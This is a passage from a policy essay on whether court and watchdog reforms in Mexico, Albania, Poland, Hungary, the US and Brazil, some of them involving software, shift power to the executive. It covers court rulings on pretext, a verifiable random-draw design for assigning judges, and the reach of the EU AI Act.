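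The commission has technical independence on paper but sits inside the agency. That is awkward because a state-owned company sells internet access in competition with the firms the commission regulates. IFT, set up in 2013, was known for regulating the dominant private operator, Carlos Slim's América Móvil. It would take a few contested decisions on spectrum or the state company to show whether the new commission is as firm with the government as IFT was with América Móvil.

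Technology was mostly absent from the Mexican reform. Moving IFT's powers to an agency with "digital" in its name took statutes and appointments, and no program took over a regulator's decisions. Technology did matter in two places. The anti-corruption ministry took over from INAI the national website where people file information requests, so it now controls both the website and the appeals. And in July 2025 Congress approved a biometric identity number for the whole population, which the digital agency helps to build. INAI would have supervised how the state handles those fingerprints and photographs, but that job now belongs to the anti-corruption minister, who sits in the same cabinet.

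### Where the discretion went

Mexico's government moved decisions from one set of officials to another. Rama promised to take decisions away from officials, but on present evidence Albania's officials still make them, and the court's ruling makes it harder to claim that the software does. The executive already controlled Albania's tenders, so using Diella has not given it control of an independent institution. It could gain such control later if the Procurement Commission, the audit office or local councils came to depend on a system that AKSHI can edit.

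Mexico's reform does not fit the definition of executive capture neatly either, because INAI no longer exists. For a citizen who asks to see a government contract, the effect is much the same as capture, or worse, since she can no longer appeal even to a captured institute. The reform transferred far more control than Albania's AI minister did, and it did not depend on modern technology.

Diella's appointment drew far more attention abroad than INAI's abolition, and it would also be easier to reverse. A new Albanian prime minister could leave Diella out of the next cabinet, while restoring INAI's autonomy would take two-thirds of both houses of Mexico's Congress and a majority of the state legislatures.

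## How can a pretext be told from a real modernisation?

Mexico's government said it closed seven watchdogs to save money, and Albania's prime minister says he wants honest tenders. Both may be telling the truth, but nobody can observe their motives directly. Judges face the same difficulty when a government gives a respectable reason for a suspicious measure. The reasoning in the rulings below applies equally to a minister who promises a faster computer system, although none of the cases involved software.

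### A retirement age with exceptions

In April 2018 a new Polish law cut the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, including for judges already in office. It immediately affected 27 of the court's 72 judges, including its president, whose constitutional term ran until 2020. Poland said it wanted to match the general retirement age and improve the age balance among the court's senior members. In *Commission v Poland (Independence of the Supreme Court)* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that such aims can be legitimate, then looked at how the law worked.

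Poland's president could let any judge stay for two more three-year periods, at his own discretion. A judge he favoured could therefore serve until 71, a year longer than under the old rule, while one he did not favour had to leave at 65. This discretion fits poorly with the aim of standardising retirement. The EU judges thought it reinforced the impression that the real aim might be to exclude a group chosen in advance. They also had serious doubts about the reform's purpose because of the explanatory memorandum to the draft law, and because the reform applied to a single court and affected almost a third of its members at once.

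The measure also did not fit its stated aim of treating judges like everyone else. Other Polish workers could retire at the general age but did not have to, so equal treatment would have given judges the same choice. Poland pointed out that 17 of the 27 affected judges had joined the court when its age limit was 65, so they had lost nothing they were promised. This is a fair argument about those 17, but it does not explain the head of state's discretion. The EU judges answered that the law still ended careers earlier than the rules in force just before the reform.

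The EU's Court of Justice never decided what Poland's government really wanted. It was enough that the government's aims were open to serious doubt and Poland could not dispel that doubt, because the rules on judges must not leave people with reasonable doubts about a court's independence. This standard is demanding for governments, and it suits courts better than most other public bodies, since a ministry can do its work while many people distrust its motives.

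### When a government has two purposes

Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states from using the permitted restrictions on rights for any hidden purpose. Before 2017, an applicant often needed direct proof of such a purpose, such as a written agreement, which is exceptionally difficult to obtain (Verfassungsblog, 2017).

The European Court of Human Rights relaxed this in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (November 2017). Ivane Merabishvili, a former prime minister, was detained before trial in 2013, after his party lost power and prosecutors charged many of its former officials. The judges recognised that governments often have several purposes at once, and that a government may welcome some political advantage while acting for its stated purpose, or may use the stated purpose as a cover. It breaches Article 18 only if the hidden purpose was "predominant". The judges may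 infer this from the context, the sequence of events, and a government's failure to produce evidence that only it holds.

Merabishvili said the authorities had detained him to remove him from politics, but the judges were not convinced. A wave of prosecutions after a change of government might be meant to destroy a rival party, or it might equally be the first chance to deal with people whom nobody could hold to account in office. Of the thirty-five accused Georgian officials, fourteen were in detention and the courts had released another fourteen on bail. The same caution is needed in Hungary and Poland today, where new governments are challenging their predecessors' appointees.

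He won on a different point. By nine votes to eight, the judges found a breach because the main purpose of his lawful detention had changed while he was held. One night in December 2013, nearly seven months into his detention, officials secretly took him from his cell to the chief prosecutor, who promised to release him in return for information about an earlier prime minister's death and the former president's bank accounts. The government denied that the meeting took place and said prison cameras kept their footage for only 24 hours, but the deputy minister who had reformed the camera system said they kept it for a month.

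A program can also stay in use after its original purpose is gone, so evidence of why a ministry built it may be weak evidence of why the ministry keeps control of it.

The "predominant purpose" test is vague, and three of the nine judges in the majority in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* rejected it. It is also hard for applicants to meet. In *Melia v. Georgia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found no hidden purpose behind the detention of an opposition politician. The Court had admitted in *Merabishvili* that governments can usually persuade it fairly easily that a restriction has a legitimate aim. It mostly examines whether the restriction was necessary to achieve that aim. András Baka's removal from Hungary's Supreme Court was one of the few cases in which it found no legitimate aim.

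### "Find the best rationale"

In March 2018 the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau, part of his department, predicted that the response rate of non-citizen households would fall by 5.1 percent. It recommended using existing government records instead.

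In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts held that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the census was reasonable, because both methods of collecting the data had gaps and the law left the choice to Ross. But Roberts did not believe Ross's explanation that the data was needed to enforce voting rights law. The case record included more than 12,000 pages of internal papers, which showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office and gave no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question and thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get a request from Homeland Security and from an immigration office. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers asked for the data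 only after Ross had contacted the attorney general himself. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of meeting their need, the Justice Department declined.

Roberts concluded that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived". He kept the ruling narrow, accepting that an agency may have unstated reasons besides its stated ones and that politics may influence its choices. Judges should normally look only at the agency's official record, unless there is a strong showing of bad faith.

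Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, warned that political opponents can easily accuse any government of pretext, and that courts could end up in an endless "morass" of discovery and policy disputes. He thought the papers proved only that Ross had wanted the question before settling on a justification, which is normal for a new minister with a programme. Roberts partly agreed, but for him the decisive fact was that the voting-rights explanation seemed to have played almost no part in the decision.

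SCOTUSblog noted that the ruling left the administration free to try again with a better reason. Two weeks later, the administration dropped the citizenship question and ordered agencies to send their citizenship records to the Census Bureau, roughly as the bureau had originally recommended.

### Eight questions for outsiders

Journalists and voters rarely see internal papers, so they need questions they can mostly answer from laws, budgets, contracts and published statistics.

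1. Was the problem documented before the government proposed the measure? Dated evidence is best, such as an audit report or years of caseload figures. Ross's staff went looking for a reason after he had chosen the measure.

2. Does the measure address that problem? Simple arithmetic often settles this. Hungary moved a few dozen cases to relieve a court that had several times the caseload of others. Exceptions are also revealing, like the Polish provision that let the head of state keep the judges he liked.

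3. Was a less intrusive option open, such as giving the institution the tool? Satterthwaite recommends that states weigh the benefits and costs of AI in the justice system against simpler technology, or none. It also matters how officials respond when somebody offers them an alternative.

4. Who holds the parameters afterwards? The answer includes whoever can edit the lists and weights, and whoever pays the contractor. It does not depend on anyone's motives. Satterthwaite gives the example of an allocation algorithm that sends cases against the government to judges who favour it.

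5. Does the same law change appointments, dismissals or budgets? New software does not require a new power to dismiss people. Measures passed separately within a few months should count too, because a government can divide a package into several laws.

6. Did the institution ask for the change or consent to it? A court that requests a case system is in a different position from one that receives it by ministerial order. But consent means little if the government chose the people who gave it.

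7. Can outsiders verify the results? Courts usually presume that officials followed the rules and let a litigant show otherwise. With SLPS, EU Law Radar argues, that presumption is "unrebuttable by construction", because litigants cannot see how the program works.

8. Was efficiency measured, and did the government act on failure? Satterthwaite reports that some states switched off court chatbots because few people used them. She also describes a randomised trial in Pakistan that compares judges who have an AI tool called JudgeGPT with judges who do not. A minister who wants faster courts has every reason to run such a trial. Acting on failure also includes repairing the harm. Poland changed its retirement rules for ordinary judges in 2018, but the European Commission complained the next year that there was still no redress mechanism, according to Agence Europe's *Polish law lowering retirement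 age of judges infringes EU law, Court confirms*.

The table applies the questions to eight cases. "Partly" means the evidence is mixed, and "unknown" means no public evidence settles the matter.

| Case and technology | Problem documented first? | Does the measure address it? | Milder option open? | Who holds the parameters or the choice? | Appointments, dismissals or budgets changed too? | Institution asked or agreed? | Can outsiders verify? | Gain measured, failure acted on? |
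|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, case transfers, 2012 (no software) | Yes | Weakly | Yes | NJO president | Yes | Partly | No | Unknown |
| Poland, 2017 package apart from the draw (no software) | Partly | Weakly | Yes | Justice minister | Yes | No | Partly | Measured, but minister kept the powers |
| Poland, SLPS alone (random draw) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Justice ministry | Yes | No | No | No |
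| Poland, 2025 regulation (draw plus a manager's choice) | No | Weakly | Yes | Ministry and court division heads | No | Disputed | Partly | Too early |
| India, voter revision in West Bengal (fixed rules) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Election Commission | Separately, in 2023 | Yes | Partly | Mostly through the courts |
| US, DOGE's contract and grant screening (language models) | Partly | Weakly | Yes | DOGE staff | Yes | Varied by agency | Partly | Savings mostly unconfirmed |
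| Albania, Diella (chatbot) | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Government IT agency | No | No independent body involved | Unknown | Too early |
| Mexico, closures of 2024 (no software) | Partly | Weakly | Yes | Mostly ministries | Yes | No | Partly | Unknown |

Every case has a "yes" in the column on milder options, so that column does not help tell a pretext from a real modernisation. With hindsight, somebody can nearly always think of a milder way to do something. What officials said when they heard of the alternative is better evidence. Hungarian officials, for example, told the Venice Commission that only the president of the overloaded court could decide which cases to move.

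Counting the good and bad answers across a row would be a mistake, because some concern motive and others effect. Albania has few bad answers mainly because Diella has done so little. Poland's 2025 regulation does poorly on evidence, since Waldemar Żurek alleged manipulation without publishing a record of it. But the regulation adds no new power over appointments, because Żurek had already inherited that power from the government he criticises.

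### Two rows that people will dispute

A defender of SLPS would call its row unfair, since many judges prefer the draw to the old system. The row has a "yes" for changes to appointments only because parliament put SLPS in the same law as the minister's new powers over court presidents. In October 2026, the Court of Justice also accepted a bench whose judge the program had drawn.

Most of that is right about motive. Judged alone, SLPS looks much more like a sincere reform than the dismissals do. But the ministry still controls the parameters, and nobody outside it can rerun a draw. The ruling changes neither fact, because a bench can be a lawful tribunal even if the ministry might be able to tamper with the next draw. SLPS is probably best described as a genuine improvement that also moved a power to the executive, and a single word such as "pretext" cannot describe both.

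India's row is contested because people disagree about whether the Election Commission's consent counts. The Commission ordered the revision itself, which seems the strongest possible evidence of consent, but the government has had two of the three votes on choosing commissioners since 2023. The Commission's consent is therefore reassuring only to people who already think it is independent, which is the point in dispute.

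Consent is better set aside here in favour of the other columns, which suggest carelessness more than a plan to help the governing party. The evidence that ministers directed the Commission is still thin. It would be stronger if messages between the home ministry and the Commission about the second check came to light, and weaker if the Commission publicly refused something the government wanted.

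### Where the questions give the wrong answer

These tests can make an honest but clumsy reform look like a pretext. Britain's abolition of the Audit Commission would do badly on several of them, although there is no sign that ministers wanted anything except a cheaper and more local system.

The size of this problem depends on how common pretexts are. Suppose 100 governments reorganise a watchdog or a court, and ten of them are hiding their purpose. The questions catch eight of the ten, but they also raise suspicion about 18 of the 90 honest governments, so only eight of the 26 suspects, or 31 percent, are guilty. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever honest reforms greatly outnumber dishonest ones. A bad row in the table is therefore a good reason to demand logs, reasons and a different operator for the software, but a poor reason to punish anyone. The table also can't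 show how often ordinary projects would fail the questions, because all eight of its cases became well known through the objections to them.

A careful government can pass these tests even when modernisation is a pretext. It could commission a study a year in advance, consult a judicial council whose members it had chosen, and put the new dismissal powers in a separate law. It could publish a program's source code while a ministry official kept editing the list of eligible judges. The court might well have accepted Ross's explanation if his staff had approached the Justice Department first and written less down, and lawyers for later ministers can learn from that ruling.

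Who holds the parameters and whether outsiders can verify the results should carry the most weight, even though they do not establish what anyone intended. They are the hardest to disguise because they concern how things stand after the change. If a draw is secret, for example, outsiders cannot check it, however well written the study supporting the change.

Another difficulty is that people's answers can depend on their politics. In March 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that irregularities in a judge's appointment do not by themselves prove that the judge lacks independence, and that courts must examine all the circumstances. Politicians in both Polish camps said the ruling supported them, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish politicians split over EU court ruling on disputed judges* (2026).

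About 3,000 Polish judges owe their posts to the council that parliament remade in 2017, and the current government's supporters tend to regard them as a single problem. Maciej Gutowski, a law professor in Poznań, took the EU court ruling as a warning to the government to give up on mass reversals, according to Polskie Radio's *Experts say EU court ruling weakens case for blanket action against disputed* (2026). Reforms are likewise better judged measure by measure than by the party behind them, as the difference between the draw and the dismissals in Poland's 2017 package shows.

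Outside bodies that judge reforms attract the same suspicion. Jaraczewski and Pech criticise the European Commission for releasing all of Poland's frozen EU money after the change of government "on the basis of mere promises". They expect authoritarian politicians to argue that EU institutions enforce the rule of law only when it suits them. Both want the rule of law restored, so their criticism does not come from the side that lost power.

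### Imagining one's opponents in the ministry

A simple check against bias is to picture the politicians one trusts least running the ministry, with the same powers and access to the same systems. Supporters of SLPS in 2018 would have had to imagine a minister like Żurek in charge of the program, as later happened. Supporters of Żurek's regulation have to imagine Zbigniew Ziobro appointing court presidents again, and those presidents' division heads choosing two of the three judges on a panel. Americans who liked DOGE's method can imagine a Democratic president's staff asking a chatbot whether each grant relates "at all" to religion. Supporters of Mexico's governing party might ask whether they would want a minister from the party that ruled for most of the twentieth century to hear their appeals for government records.

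The exercise does not require judging the current minister's motives, because even an honest minister's power will pass to a successor who may not be honest. People of every party can do the same exercise, though they will have different names in mind.

This check can frighten people too easily, because almost any useful power, including the power to collect taxes, looks dangerous in an enemy's hands. It works better when narrowed to what the opponents could do before a court, a colleague or an election stopped them, and whether anyone could undo it afterwards. A ministry that pays for the courts' computers passes fairly comfortably, since judges would notice if the money stopped, but one that can quietly change which judges are eligible for a case fails, because the judgment may be final before anyone finds out.

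The check also favours the status quo, which helps whoever filled the posts last. Under it, Hungary's new majority would have to refuse any power that Viktor Orbán could have abused, so many of his appointees would stay in office. In such a country, the check has to cover the existing arrangement as well as the proposed one, because half the voters already distrust some of the people in office.

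## When does automation protect independence, and what safeguards does it need?

Politicians of any party can also abuse an institution that works on paper. In Poland's court divisions and Hungary's Constitutional Court, one person used to choose who handled a case. When the Venice Commission looked for a safer way to move cases out of Budapest, it suggested a computerised system, among other options.

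Slow courts do harm too. Satterthwaite notes that about a third of the world's prisoners are awaiting trial. In Nigeria, a non-governmental group called Citizens' Gavel is testing software that scans a prosecutor's paper file and drafts an opinion on whether the prisoner could go free before trial. The group hopes to cut the time between arrest and release from months to days. A judiciary that rejected every such tool to protect its independence would harm people awaiting trial.

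The two most important safeguards are outsiders' ability to recompute results and the institution's control of the program, and each can partly replace the other. It matters less who owns the program if outsiders can recompute its results, but the institution needs to control the program if they can't, as with an AI system that summarises evidence or suggests an outcome.

### Tools that Brazil's courts and auditors run

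Brazil's judiciary builds much of its own AI. The Supreme Court developed VICTOR, which checks whether appeals are admissible, with the University of Brasília. In December 2024 it introduced MARIA, a generative system that drafts case summaries for staff to correct. The justice ministry runs neither tool. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, sets the rules on AI. Judges hold nine of its fifteen seats, and the president of the Supreme Court chairs it. Its March 2025 resolution requires human supervision and requires courts to classify their systems by risk.

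Measured results are scarcer. The well-known figure for the time VICTOR saves comes from a 2020 article that Satterthwaite cites, and it covers a single step in an appeal. Brazil's courts ended 2024 with about three million fewer pending cases than a year earlier. This was a real improvement, but much of it came from closing old lawsuits over small tax debts under a rule that the council adopted in February 2024 and that courts could apply without AI. To find out what the tools add, the council could give them to some courts before others and compare the results, much as the Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT does with individual judges.

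A court that runs its own tools can still be vulnerable to litigants. Brazil's Supreme Court told Satterthwaite that frequent litigants might gain from AI in court administration, and she adds that sophisticated users could manipulate the sorting of cases. For example, a bank with thousands of appeals could learn which phrases get a file through the sorting.

Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, examines government spending on behalf of Congress. One of its tools, Alice, scans newly published tender notices and flags suspicious terms for auditors, so they can step in before anyone signs a contract. Alice can therefore catch rigged criteria, which a program that only scores bids would miss. Alice came from the comptroller general's office, part of the executive. This need not compromise the audit court, because its own auditors decide which warnings to pursue. It would be a problem if the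 comptroller could change what Alice flags without telling the auditors.

Whether a tool's statistics help judges or threaten them also depends on who runs it. Satterthwaite mentions programs that could look for racial disparities in sentencing, and a court might use the results to correct itself. A minister could use the same figures to find judges he considers too lenient. Since 2019, France has forbidden analytics that predict how individual judges will rule. The ban protects judges from profiling, but it also seems to stop journalists from showing that sensitive cases go to judges who usually side with the government.

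An institution's control over its own automated systems also protects it less if the government can replace its leaders. Mexico's Supreme Court has an AI system, Sor Juana, that puts rulings into plain language and drafts press releases. In 2025 Mexico filled every seat on the court by popular election. Only three sitting justices kept their seats, and the new court took over Sor Juana.

### A draw that anyone can check

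Case allocation is the easiest court task to make verifiable, because a draw has only one correct result once the rules, the list of judges and the random number are fixed. Jan Żankowski, the engineer who studied the description of SLPS, suggested publishing the inputs and taking the randomness from outside the ministry. Standard cryptography allows a stricter version, which needs no AI:

1. The court publishes the program and its rules.
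2. When a case arrives, the program writes a file containing the case number, the eligible judges, their weights and every exclusion with its reason. The court publishes a fingerprint of this file, a string of 64 characters that a standard formula computes from the contents. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same one.
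3. The court waits for a public random number that nobody controls. A group of universities, companies and other organisations runs one such service, drand, which publishes a new number every few seconds. The court has to announce beforehand which number it will use, such as the first one after noon the next day.
4. The published program combines that number with the case number and picks a judge.
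5. The court shows the file to the parties, who can recompute both the fingerprint and the draw.

The fingerprint lets the court commit to a list without publicly revealing which judges are ill. The file must also contain a long random password. Ten judges can be present or absent in only 1,024 combinations, so without the password an outsider could compute the fingerprint of each combination until one matched.

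Suppose a court has ten judges. Judge C manages a department and judge I works part-time, so each should receive half the normal share of cases. Judge G is on leave.

| Judge | Weight | Winning numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1–100 |
| B | 100 | 101–200 |
| C | 50 | 201–250 |
| D | 100 | 251–350 |
| E | 100 | 351–450 |
| F | 100 | 451–550 |
| G | 0 | none |
| H | 100 | 551–650 |
| I | 50 | 651–700 |
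| J | 100 | 701–800 |

The weights add up to 800. Suppose the program combines the public number with the case number and gets 58,203,617, though in practice the result has more than seventy digits. Dividing by 800 leaves a remainder of 417. Adding one gives 418, so judge E gets the case. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation on a phone.

An official who could see the number before the list was final could avoid judge E by marking judge D as absent. The total would fall to 700, the remainder would become 17 and the case would go to judge A. If he disliked A too, he could try another absence. The fingerprint prevents this by fixing the list before anyone knows the number. Because the court also announces which random number it will use, nobody can repeat the draw until it gives the result they want.

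Courts sometimes have good reason to draw a second judge for a case, such as when the first is related to a party. A public log should then show the first result, who ordered the new draw and why. If every entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, deleting an entry leaves a mismatch in the next. A bar association could keep a copy of the log and check each day's draws automatically.

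No national court system seems to have combined all these steps, although each is well tested elsewhere. With all of them in place, a justice ministry could own the program and still be unable to change a result secretly. In Poland, they would settle whether anyone has altered a draw, which neither side can establish now.

### What a fair draw cannot prevent

Someone who cannot alter the draw can still change what happens before or after it. The table shows a hypothetical case with ten equally weighted judges, three of whom the government favours.

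| What someone does | Chance that a favoured judge gets the case |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| Falsely lists four other judges as absent | 50% |
| Takes the case from an unwanted judge once and draws again | 53% |
| Does this up to twice | 71% |
| Gives three of the other seven posts to favoured judges | 60% |

The draw itself would pass every check in all five rows. False absences are the easiest to catch, because each judge can look up her own entry. A court can make them harder to arrange by finalizing the list of absences each week before that week's cases arrive. Reassignment needs written grounds for taking a case from a judge and a way to challenge the decision. This is also why the Advocate General in the Rowicz case objected more to the withdrawal of cases than to the draw. No procedure for allocating cases can help with the last row, because the court itself would have changed,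 even though the draw was fair.

Court clerks can also influence which judges hear a case. They can classify a tax dispute as an ordinary commercial case, which sends it to a different group of judges, or hold a file until most judges are on holiday.

Litigants can also cheat. A company could file the same claim five times, see which judges it gets and drop four of the claims. This would give it an 83 percent chance of getting at least one of three preferred judges. Courts can prevent this by sending every repeated claim to the judge who received the first one.

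German courts allocate cases verifiably without software. The judges of each court elect a committee, which decides before the year begins how to distribute the cases, for example by the first letter of the defendant's surname. Anyone with the plan can work out which judge should get a case. But a claimant can do this before filing, and might choose which of several defendants to name first to get a preferred judge. A random draw prevents this.

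### Should judges or ministries run the computers?

Nobody can check a drafting or summarising tool by recomputing its output with a list and a phone, so it matters more who controls the tool. Satterthwaite recommends that judges decide whether courts use AI and which tools they use. She wants judges to consult lawyers, technologists and the public, test tools in pilot projects, and publish key information about the tools so that people can challenge them in court. She also recommends that judges supervise case-management tools.

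A UN special rapporteur is an independent expert who reports to the United Nations and can write to governments but cannot give them orders. A government with a compliant parliament could ignore a rapporteur's recommendations without legal consequences. It could also claim to follow them if it had already chosen the judges who would make the decisions.

The Consultative Council of European Judges, which advises the Council of Europe, accepted in its Opinion No. 26 (2023) that technology can aid judges. It wanted judges to help design and introduce the systems, and it warned against letting the other branches of government use them to gain influence over courts. The opinion is not binding, but European judges often cite the council's opinions when they decide what independence requires, so it could still affect a government through a ruling.

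German courts have ruled on a ministry's control of the ordinary office computers that judges use. In the state of Hesse, a central IT agency under the finance ministry ran the courts' network, where judges stored their drafts. Several judges sued because the agency's administrators could have read their files. The case went to the service courts, which hear disputes between judges and the authorities that supervise them. In 2010 the Hessian appeal court for service cases allowed the agency to run the network only under binding rules on how it handled judges' documents. It also required the justice ministry to let the judges' elected representatives help check that the agency followed those rules. The judges wanted the agency removed altogether, but the Federal Court of Justice rejected their appeal in 2011, and the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up the case in 2013.

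This compromise suits countries whose courts are too small to run their own computers. It lets a ministry own the system but gives judges a way to see what the ministry does with it. An individual judge can enforce it by suing, whereas the judge in the Polish case had no remedy when she lost her cases. The German rulings rest on the constitution's guarantee of judicial independence, which can be changed only by two-thirds of both federal chambers. Hungary's experience shows that one party can win a two-thirds majority. The rulings also concerned access to documents, so a court would have to extend them to software that allocates cases or suggests outcomes.

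### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Satterthwaite describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI and reports that 16 countries, several of them outside Europe, had signed it by July 2025. Article 5 requires each country that joins to take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI systems to undermine democratic institutions, judicial independence or the separation of powers.

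Article 5 comes closer than any other treaty provision to prohibiting executive capture by software. But a government can argue that it sought to protect the courts even if its measures failed. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe. Countries that join report to a conference of their own representatives, and no international court hears individuals' complaints under the treaty. A government with a compliant parliament could decline to ratify it, adopt a weak law to comply with it, or leave on a few months' notice. The treaty also covers only AI systems, so it does not apply to a random draw run by a ministry.

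### Does the EU's AI Act cover case allocation?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has more force, because it binds member states directly and authorities can impose penalties under it. It allows some uses of AI that it classes as "high-risk", but requires the systems to have documentation, logs and human oversight. One such use is helping a judicial authority research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts.

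Most of the tools that worry critics of China's smart courts would be classified as high-risk in Europe. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include in this category software that analyses the facts of a case, finds precedents and suggests how they apply, but not a keyword search. VICTOR would probably be high-risk too, since the Commission says that a system which recommends whether a case is admissible cannot use the exemptions for narrow or preparatory tasks, even if court staff review its advice.

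The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, which lists draft examples, treats using AI to assign cases by judges' specialisation, workload or holidays as an "ancillary administrative" activity. That classification could change if the system also decided something about the case itself, such as whether the court has jurisdiction or whether one judge or a panel should hear it. SLPS is probably further outside the Act, since a random draw is not obviously AI.

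The Commission's reading relies on the Act's preamble. Recital 61 exempts purely ancillary work that does not affect how a court handles a particular case, such as removing names from judgments. Choosing the judge seems different from removing names. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation in the Hungarian dormitory case because an official had chosen which court would hear it. Satterthwaite also argues that procedural and administrative acts can affect human rights as much as the decision in a case does. Popotas, citing an OECD report, writes that the Act's requirements cover tools for case management and court administration, but the Commission's draft contradicts this.

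The best defence of the draft is that a small court using software to keep track of holidays should not need the paperwork required for a system that drafts judgments. The high-risk rules might even do harm when cases are allocated at random, because they require that a person be able to override the system's output. That safeguard makes sense for a draft judgment, but in a random draw the main danger is an official who can override the result. A rule that outsiders must be able to recompute every allocation would serve litigants better, but the Act has no such rule.

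According to the European Commission, the justice category also does not cover bodies that manage and govern the courts without deciding cases. Poland's justice ministry and Hungary's National Judicial Office are such bodies. However, the Act has a separate category for AI that evaluates workers or allocates tasks according to their behaviour, and the EU's Court of Justice has treated judges as workers in disputes over matters such as leave and pensions. Software that scored judges on how often they depart from a recommendation might therefore be high-risk under that category, though no court has tested this.

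Other independent institutions get even less protection. The election category covers AI meant to influence how people vote, such as targeted political advertising. The European Commission says the category excludes automatic ballot counters. The category also seems to exclude programs that match names on voter rolls. The Act has no category for audit offices or central banks.

The rules for these uses also do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment signed that July (published on EUR-Lex) delayed them to 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), was that Europe's standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. They published one standard in October 2026. Systems already in use on the new date come under the rules only after a significant change in design, although those meant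 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A ministry that installs an AI system in its courts in 2027 could therefore have about three years before it must comply. By comparison, Poland's justice minister replaced a large share of court presidents in six months. The draft guidelines are not binding, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) gives the end of the year as the expected date for the final version.

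### Who would enforce it against a captured state?

According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, states must put either their data protection authority or a body that meets the same legal conditions in charge of enforcement for AI in the courts. The chosen body's inspections may not interfere with judges' judicial work. Popotas is uneasy about the arrangement because these bodies would supervise part of what courts do. His concern is reasonable, but without this arrangement nobody outside the courts would check the software.

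The authority has considerable formal powers. It can order an operator to correct or withdraw a system within 15 working days, and it can overrule a supplier that has wrongly classified its system as low-risk. Anyone may file a complaint. People affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can demand an explanation of the system's role, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

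These powers help only if the national authority wants to use them. The Commission's AI Office polices some systems directly, but the July amendment excludes AI for the administration of justice from the office's exclusive powers, according to EUR-Lex. Other member states and the Commission can review a national authority's decision only once it has restricted a system. If the authority does nothing, the Commission has to sue the state for breaking EU law, as it did over the retirement ages of Hungarian and Polish judges.

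A compliant parliament cannot repeal the Act, and a national judge may refuse to apply a domestic law that conflicts with it. But parliament can decide how far fines apply to public bodies and influence who runs the authority. EU law requires data protection authorities to be fully independent, and Hungary broke that rule during the same overhaul that created the National Judicial Office. Its parliament abolished the office of the data protection commissioner at the end of 2011, almost three years before his term was due to end, and set up a new authority under a different head. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in April 2014, but the commissioner did not get his post back.
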